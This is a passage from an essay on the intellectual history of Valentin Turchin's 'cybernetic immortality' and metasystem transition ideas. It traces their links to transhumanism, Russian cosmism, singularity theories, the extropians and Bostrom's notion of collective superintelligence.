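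The dedication also doesn't show where the book's ideas came from. Goertzel says he became absorbed in its basic theme between the ages of six and nine, when he was reading science fiction and Asian history. He chose the word "cosmism" for lack of a better one, because "transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity. The book has no references, and he warned that the thinkers he names are not necessarily his main influences. The blog version, Goertzel's *What Is Cosmism?*, includes a short history of the word that covers the Russian cosmists, especially the space theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, but not Turchin.

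Goertzel thought Turchin would have agreed with most of the book and argued entertainingly about the rest. The blog version opens with ten convictions, mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco, that suggest where Turchin would have agreed and disagreed. One is that intelligent life will come to steer the evolution of the cosmos, which is very close to Turchin's own view. Another is that some people will transfer their minds to computers and then merge with each other and with AIs, which resembles Turchin's super-beings. But the list also includes a promise to resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future", and Turchin had rejected personal resurrection in 1970.

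Goertzel and Turchin also differ in their values. Goertzel's cosmism seeks joy, growth and freedom for all beings. I doubt Turchin would have put joy first. He cared most about contributing to cosmic evolution, and he wanted people to discard any traditional value that conflicted with this as ruthlessly as they suppress animal instincts. He valued freedom, but largely for what free people create.

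### How uploading entered Principia Cybernetica

Ideas also moved from transhumanism into Turchin's own circle. The original Manifesto named no technique for achieving cybernetic immortality. In August 1993 Turchin, Joslyn and Heylighen wrote a page on the subject, *Cybernetic Immortality*, for Principia Cybernetica Web, and they revised it in March 1997. The revised text offers "uploading" as one way to achieve it. The page does not mark the changes, but the passage on uploading refers to the project's research on learning webs, which Heylighen and Bollen first tested in 1995. At least the present form of that passage must therefore date from after 1993, and Heylighen is its most likely author.

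Uploading usually means copying a brain. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, described three steps: scan the brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons, and run the result on a powerful computer. In the Principia Cybernetica version, a computer learns a person's associations by working closely with them rather than by scanning their brain, until it can anticipate every reaction and desire. By then the two work together so constantly that separating them is meaningless. If the person dies, the computer might carry on "as if nothing had happened", and the three men thought one could then say that the mind had survived.

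One objection is that a good imitation need not be the same person. Bostrom noted that transhumanists disagree about whether even a scanned brain would be the same person, and a copy that learns from its user is a harder case. If the computer answered letters exactly as its user would while the user was alive in the next room, nobody would think the computer was the user, and the user's death would change nothing inside the computer. The computer also learns only from what the user says and does, so it would not capture a memory that never affects either.

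The proposal is doubtful even by Turchin's standard, that a person survives if the person's organization does. Two systems can give the same responses and be organized quite differently. A scan is at least meant to copy the organization, while a computer that predicts behaviour may reproduce only the behaviour. The best reply is that the person and the computer have merged, but anticipating a person's thoughts is different from taking over the thinking, and the brain in this example goes on working until it dies. If the machine had gradually taken over parts of the person's thinking, the process would resemble the gradual replacement of the body's material, on which the Manifesto relies.

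The argument for immortality changed too. In 1989 Turchin and Joslyn objected that death destroys a source of new ideas. The later page adds that death also destroys knowledge, since people pass on only a tiny part of what they know, while computers can store huge amounts. This is a weaker reason for immortality, because a very good record might preserve the knowledge without preserving the person.

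### Turchin's absence from Bostrom's history

Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, does not mention Turchin in his history of the movement, nor Tsiolkovsky or Nikolai Fedorov, the central figure of Russian cosmism. He starts with the Epic of Gilgamesh and the Enlightenment, then covers the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, Robert Ettinger (who launched the idea of freezing the dead for later revival), the futurist FM-2030, and Max More's extropians.

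Bostrom's history suggests that Turchin was not part of the standard story of transhumanism in 2005, though one history cannot show that transhumanists had not read him. It also offers a possible reason for his absence. Bostrom connects transhumanism with individual liberty, and describes post-war futurists who had become suspicious of "collectively orchestrated social change" and put their hopes in technology instead. Turchin had more cause than most to share that suspicion, yet he believed the next step was for individuals to unite. Bostrom also reports that Teilhard's idea of a global consciousness, in its later cosmological form, had not caught on among transhumanists.

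Turchin's theory later reached the movement's scholarly journal. In 2015 the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, published the Global Brain Institute's theory of human metasystem transitions. The paper cited Turchin, but it came from Heylighen's circle, so it does not show that he had a separate following.

### The trail in Russia

The Russian version of the Manifesto, *Кибернетический манифест*, is on the website of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow and is bolder than the English in places. The English text says only that a person could "perhaps" survive a complete change of material, but in the Russian, Turchin and Joslyn see no reason why the change should not go as far as one likes, including entirely new materials and an unlimited lifespan. They also explain that people would be born, grow up and live as adults much as they do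 now before accepting or declining integration into a super-being. Those who decline fare worse than in the English text, because the Russian says they can only supply material for the super-beings.

This proves that the text was available, but not that Russian transhumanists used it. There is little other evidence, and some of it can be confusing because other authors share the surname. *Alexei Turchin*, an author profile on a transhumanist website, describes a different man, born in Moscow in 1973, who has been active in the Russian transhumanist movement since 2007 and writes on life extension and existential risk. Another author, Peter Turchin, is Valentin's son and is known for mathematical studies of history.

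Russian scholars who look for native roots of transhumanism tend to go further back than Turchin. Tikhonova (2021), in *The Transhumanism, the Science and the Pseudoscience*, cites several who claim that Russian cosmism came first, and answers that continuity between ideas is not plagiarism. She regards transhumanism as an English-language movement and assigns its early phase, from the 1960s to the 1980s, to Ettinger and FM-2030. Tumarkina (2023), in *The Evolution of Death and Immortality Ideas from Russian Cosmism to Synergy*, starts with the cosmists and gives Fedorov special attention. Goertzel comes closest to connecting Turchin with these thinkers, but he took his summary of Tsiolkovsky from Wikipedia and never compared Tsiolkovsky's arguments with Turchin's.

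Turchin and Joslyn used the phrase "cybernetic immortality" in 1989. The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011 to move a person's mind into an artificial body by 2045, also uses it. By 2014 the phrase was in the title of a Russian philosophy article, Demin's *«Кибернетическое бессмертие» и трансформация природы человека* ("Cybernetic immortality" and the transformation of human nature). Itskov could have got it from Turchin and Joslyn, directly or through others, but the two words are easy to put together independently. His plan also differed from theirs, since he wanted to give individuals new bodies, which is much closer to uploading than to a union of nervous systems.

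The Russian organizations also fit easily among Western ones. *Transhumanism as the social movement* (Cheremnykh and Gubanov 2024) examines the programmes of the Russian Transhumanist Movement and Russia 2045 alongside those of Humanity+ and Alcor, an American company that freezes the dead. *Transhumanism on a possibility of real immortality* (Gubanov and Cheremnykh 2024) defends the possibility of immortality partly on the principle that information does not depend on the particular material that carries it. Turchin's case rests on a similar idea, and Graham's foreword to Turchin highlights his view that principles of organization matter more than substance. But anyone who believes in uploading needs some version of that principle, so a Russian transhumanist could have learned it from Bostrom or Moravec as easily as from Turchin.

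## Where does Turchin appear in writing on the singularity and collective superintelligence?

Turchin has a small place in writing on the technological singularity, a predicted break in history caused by accelerating technology or greater-than-human intelligence. Writers disagree about what the break would consist of. Anders Sandberg's 2010 paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* sorts their definitions into nine meanings and cites Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* under one of them. *The Transhumanist Reader*, an anthology of the movement, reprinted the paper in 2013.

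### Nine meanings of "singularity"

| Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still, in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces something smarter than humans |
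| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict |
| Phase transition | Humanity or its successors shift to a new form of organization |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains and more instability, until a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in a finite time |

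Sandberg put Turchin under phase transition, with Teilhard and Heylighen. In physics, a phase transition is a change such as freezing, in which the same molecules take up a new arrangement. Sandberg's category is wider than Turchin's theory because it also covers artificial intelligences succeeding humanity without any individuals joining together. It falls outside the three major groupings Sandberg saw among his nine categories: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

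The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines, so it can build a better machine, which can build a better one still. A single machine could go through this process alone. A metasystem transition needs at least one existing system to come under a new level of control, and the result need not be more intelligent than its parts. An example is the conscript army, which Turchin and Joslyn counted as a metasystem transition.

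The two ideas also differ in how easy they are to model. Sandberg devoted most of the paper to growth. In one simple model, knowledge X grows at the rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps people find more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if φ is 2, g is 1 and knowledge starts at 1, it reaches 2 after 0.5 units of time, 10 after 0.9 and 100 after 0.99, and grows without limit as time approaches 1. Sandberg did not take such infinities literally. They suggest a coming change of regime, after which the model no longer applies.

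He had no such equation for the metasystem transition. He called it "largely qualitative" as a model of the singularity, and "undefined" without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. For a union of people, that model would have to describe how much they exchange, what happens when they disagree, and what the new control can make them do. Turchin named the parts, the A's and the controlling X, but gave no rule for when X appears or how strong it becomes.

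Sandberg thought that past transitions in biology and society could at least supply analogies. He also asked whether similar circumstances would lead to similar forms of organization. The answer matters for Turchin's forecast because, if transitions can go in different directions, even a new level of control that is certain to emerge might be a world state, or the contented ant society Turchin feared, instead of a super-being.

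### Heylighen on accelerating innovation

Heylighen had already tried to connect growth models with Turchin's theory in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007). He first argued that competition favours whoever gets more output from fewer resources, and that the savings leave more time and energy for research, which brings further savings. He called this "ephemeralization", a term he took from the designer Buckminster Fuller. His best example is communication. He estimated that a letter carried on horseback moved information at about 0.03 bits per second, the telegraph at 3, the first computer links of the 1960s at 300, and the fastest fibre-optic cables of his own day at billions.

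Stigmergy speeds up invention as well, because some of the people who use a shared medium improve the medium itself.

For a mathematical version, Heylighen used a model of world population by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. N is the number of people and T is the productivity of their technology:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, population grows until it reaches bT, the number of people that technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more of it and when there are more people to invent things. If the population N stays close to bT, technology grows roughly in proportion to T squared. This is the case in which φ is 2, so the model has a singularity.

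The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. Then families became smaller and the model stopped fitting. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had extrapolated the earlier curve to a "doomsday" on Friday 13 November 2026. Heylighen argued that the feedback now depended on people's abilities rather than their number. Parents with fewer children invest more in each, and healthier, better-educated people invent more. This is plausible, but he admitted that "human potential" is difficult to quantify, so the close fit for population is not evidence for the new version of the model.

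Heylighen wrote that he believed the acceleration "does point to" a higher level of organization, which he identified with Turchin's metasystem transition. But neither equation describes control, and the same curve could describe rival states that invent things faster and faster and never unite. Turchin's theory is therefore a way to interpret the curve, which gives the theory little support. The case for union has to rest on Heylighen's separate argument that institutions and shared media evolve to reduce conflict, and the main difficulty for that argument is the free-rider problem.

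Heylighen described his view as "somewhat more cautious" than that of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity. Kurzweil argued that technology keeps accelerating because each stage supplies the tools for the next, and when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. He expected the singularity in 2045. Heylighen cited this date along with other forecasts, which ranged from as early as 2005, by Vernor Vinge, to as late as 2062, based on population and finance. He thought any such date was less reliable and less important than the change of organization it stood for. He saw a singularity as the point where extrapolation fails. Still, he expected something momentous, probably within his own lifetime, and a system more intelligent than anyone can now imagine.

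### Histories and extropians

Early writers on the singularity could easily have found Turchin's work. John Smart's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) leaves him out of its history of the idea, which runs from the computer pioneers Alan Turing and John von Neumann through Good, Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, FM-2030 and the roboticist Hans Moravec to Vinge. Yet Smart's list of links includes Heylighen's page "The Socio-Technological Singularity" on the Principia Cybernetica Web, which also carried Turchin's writings. Smart called his history brief and promised a longer one, so the omission mainly reflects which names came to mind first in 2001.

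In his own account of evolution, Smart described a series of stages, from atoms and molecules through genes, neurons and ideas to technology, and argued that each represents information with less space, matter, energy and time than the one before. He concluded that information processing can become free of the limits of any particular material, much as Turchin thought a person's organization might. But Smart compared the stages by speed and efficiency, whereas Turchin asked which level controls which.

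Turchin would have been an awkward ancestor for Max More's extropians, another group in which one might expect to find him. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, thought the movement's distinctive feature was its combination of extreme technological optimism with libertarian politics, whereas the Manifesto looked forward to a world government and to individuals giving up their separateness. Goertzel traced the movement from a first issue of *Extropy* in 1988, printed in 50 copies, to a magazine with several thousand subscribers and a very active mailing list. When extropians and their friends debated Vinge's singularity in 1998, they argued mostly about how fast superhuman minds could change the world and whether anyone could predict the result. The idea of everyone combining into one being also came up, but under Teilhard's name.

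Alexander Chislenko seems the extropian most likely to have known Turchin's work. According to Fandom's *Alexander Chislenko*, he left Leningrad for Boston in 1989 and wrote many speculative essays on the future before his death in 2000. Goertzel knew him well and attributed Chislenko's libertarianism to his years under Soviet rule. Turchin also lived under Soviet rule but did not become an individualist.

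Chislenko's *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (1997) does not mention Turchin, though parts of it read like a reply to him. Chislenko argued that competing systems need complexity, integration and what he called liquidity, the ability of a structure to move between materials and to recombine. A body that contained every useful function would be clumsy and slow to evolve, so people use detachable tools instead. He called a person extended this way a "fyborg", short for functional cyborg.

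He then wrote that people used to direct small, specialized tools, but the machine economy now provides the general structure, and each human is becoming "a specialized tool in the automated distributed system". In an advanced system, people might serve as "semantic sensors", judging what things mean and what they are worth while machines organize the flow of knowledge. In Turchin's terms, this is a metasystem transition with people among the controlled parts. Turchin, however, kept the human user at the top of the computer's hierarchy.

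Chislenko also cared less about survival than Turchin and Joslyn did. They expected immortal persons to change, but wanted something of the person to last. Chislenko expected people who could redesign themselves to repeatedly change beyond recognition, which he called "death forward", and thought identities might eventually dissolve.

Chislenko designed systems that recommend things to people based on the ratings of others with similar tastes. These systems resemble the learning web of Heylighen and Bollen. Goertzel reported that Chislenko hoped to coordinate the whole process through small payments. Such a market has no controller, so it is closer to Heylighen's later Global Brain than to Turchin's metasystem. These similarities do not establish that Turchin influenced him. One essay cannot show that Chislenko had never read Turchin, let alone that no other extropian had, but he could have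 found everything his argument needs in cybernetics, economics and computer science.

### Collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a different account of collective superintelligence. The EA Forum's entry *collective superintelligence* describes it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, adds that such a system is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done at the same time. Adding more intellects or organizing them better improves the system.

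This definition depends entirely on performance. A super-being is defined by how its members are connected and what controls them, so it could in principle perform badly. Suppose ten thousand AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, post their results on a shared board and take up whatever work they find there. If they far outperformed every existing organization in science, law, engineering and most other fields, they would be a collective superintelligence. But they would not be a metasystem as Turchin first defined it, because no subsystem directs them. Heylighen might still count them as one, because he allows a shared medium to take the controller's place.

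If a sixth program assigns work to five mediocre agents, checks it and replaces any agent that fails, the team has a new level of control, but that doesn't make it superintelligent.

In the Principia Cybernetica summary, Turchin counted three levels of control as soon as a translator turned a user's Fortran program into machine instructions. By that standard, nearly any program that coordinates AI agents brings about a metasystem transition, so the term is a poor guide to how important the event is.

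A better test is Turchin's prediction that the controlled parts multiply afterwards. His example was the genetic code. Once proteins were coded by sequences of four kinds of nucleotide, those sequences grew into molecules with many thousands of nucleotides. An AI team would fit this pattern if someone found a good way to coordinate a few agents and this led to an increase in their number. Bostrom's definition does not require this order. The test is still hard to apply, since a company might run more agents simply because computing had become cheaper.

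Neither team, however well it performed, would be a super-being in the Manifesto's sense, which requires people with connected nervous systems. Bostrom came nearer to that idea in a passage quoted on organism.earth, where he asked whether the Internet might become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and contain a single unified intellect. He thought it at least conceivable that a web-based system with abundant computing power could become superintelligent once it acquired one missing ingredient. The new mind would arise in the network without uniting people, as in Goertzel's early forecast.

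Bostrom also pointed out that a more collectively intelligent society, by his definition, is not necessarily wiser or better off. A system that exploited its members could meet the definition. Turchin thought such a system would lose its creativity and eventually perform worse as a result. If he was wrong, Bostrom's definition covers a possibility that Turchin was too optimistic to take seriously.

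Writing on the Global Brain and writing on superintelligence overlapped, partly through people who had worked with Turchin. CLEA lists a 2014 chapter by Heylighen on the road to "a Global Superintelligence", in a book about the singularity that Goertzel co-edited. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) discussed Bostrom's book together with Weaver and Veitas's work on "open-ended intelligence". He took Bostrom to favour heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps restricting it to a small set of government-approved researchers. This overlap does not make Turchin a source of Bostrom's concept of superintelligence, which does not depend on a theory of control.

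### Metasystem transitions and major transitions

Biologists have their own theory of how separate things become one, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Anyone who now predicts a merger of people and AI can use this theory without having heard of Turchin. In many of the transitions the book describes, things that once reproduced independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, for example, descend from free-living bacteria and now multiply only inside cells. Other transitions, such as the origin of human language, changed how life stores and passes on information.

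The two theories overlap enough that Sandberg cited the biologists' work when he explained the metasystem transition. Both include the first many-celled organisms and human society. But the Manifesto's list of major events, reproduced on organism.earth's page of Turchin quotations, also includes the emergence of intelligent organisms. At that step, a brain gained control over its own associations, but no independent creatures joined together, and the animal reproduced as before. The same is true of most of Turchin's sequence from movement to thinking. Sexual reproduction, by contrast, is a major transition for the biologists because an individual then needs a partner to reproduce, although no new subsystem controls the pair.

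If the parts of a whole once reproduced independently, some may still gain by reproducing at its expense, so Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had to explain what keeps them in check. Turchin's definition, by contrast, assumes that control has already been achieved, so Heylighen and Campbell had to add an account of free riders.

If an AI assistant comes to steer most of a person's decisions, the two meet Turchin's criterion because there is a new level of control. But they have not merged by the biologists' criterion of reproduction, because the person can still have children without the assistant, and the company that runs the assistant can copy it without the person. The global brains that Susan Schneider forecast in 2026 could likewise be metasystems long before they were individuals in the biological sense.
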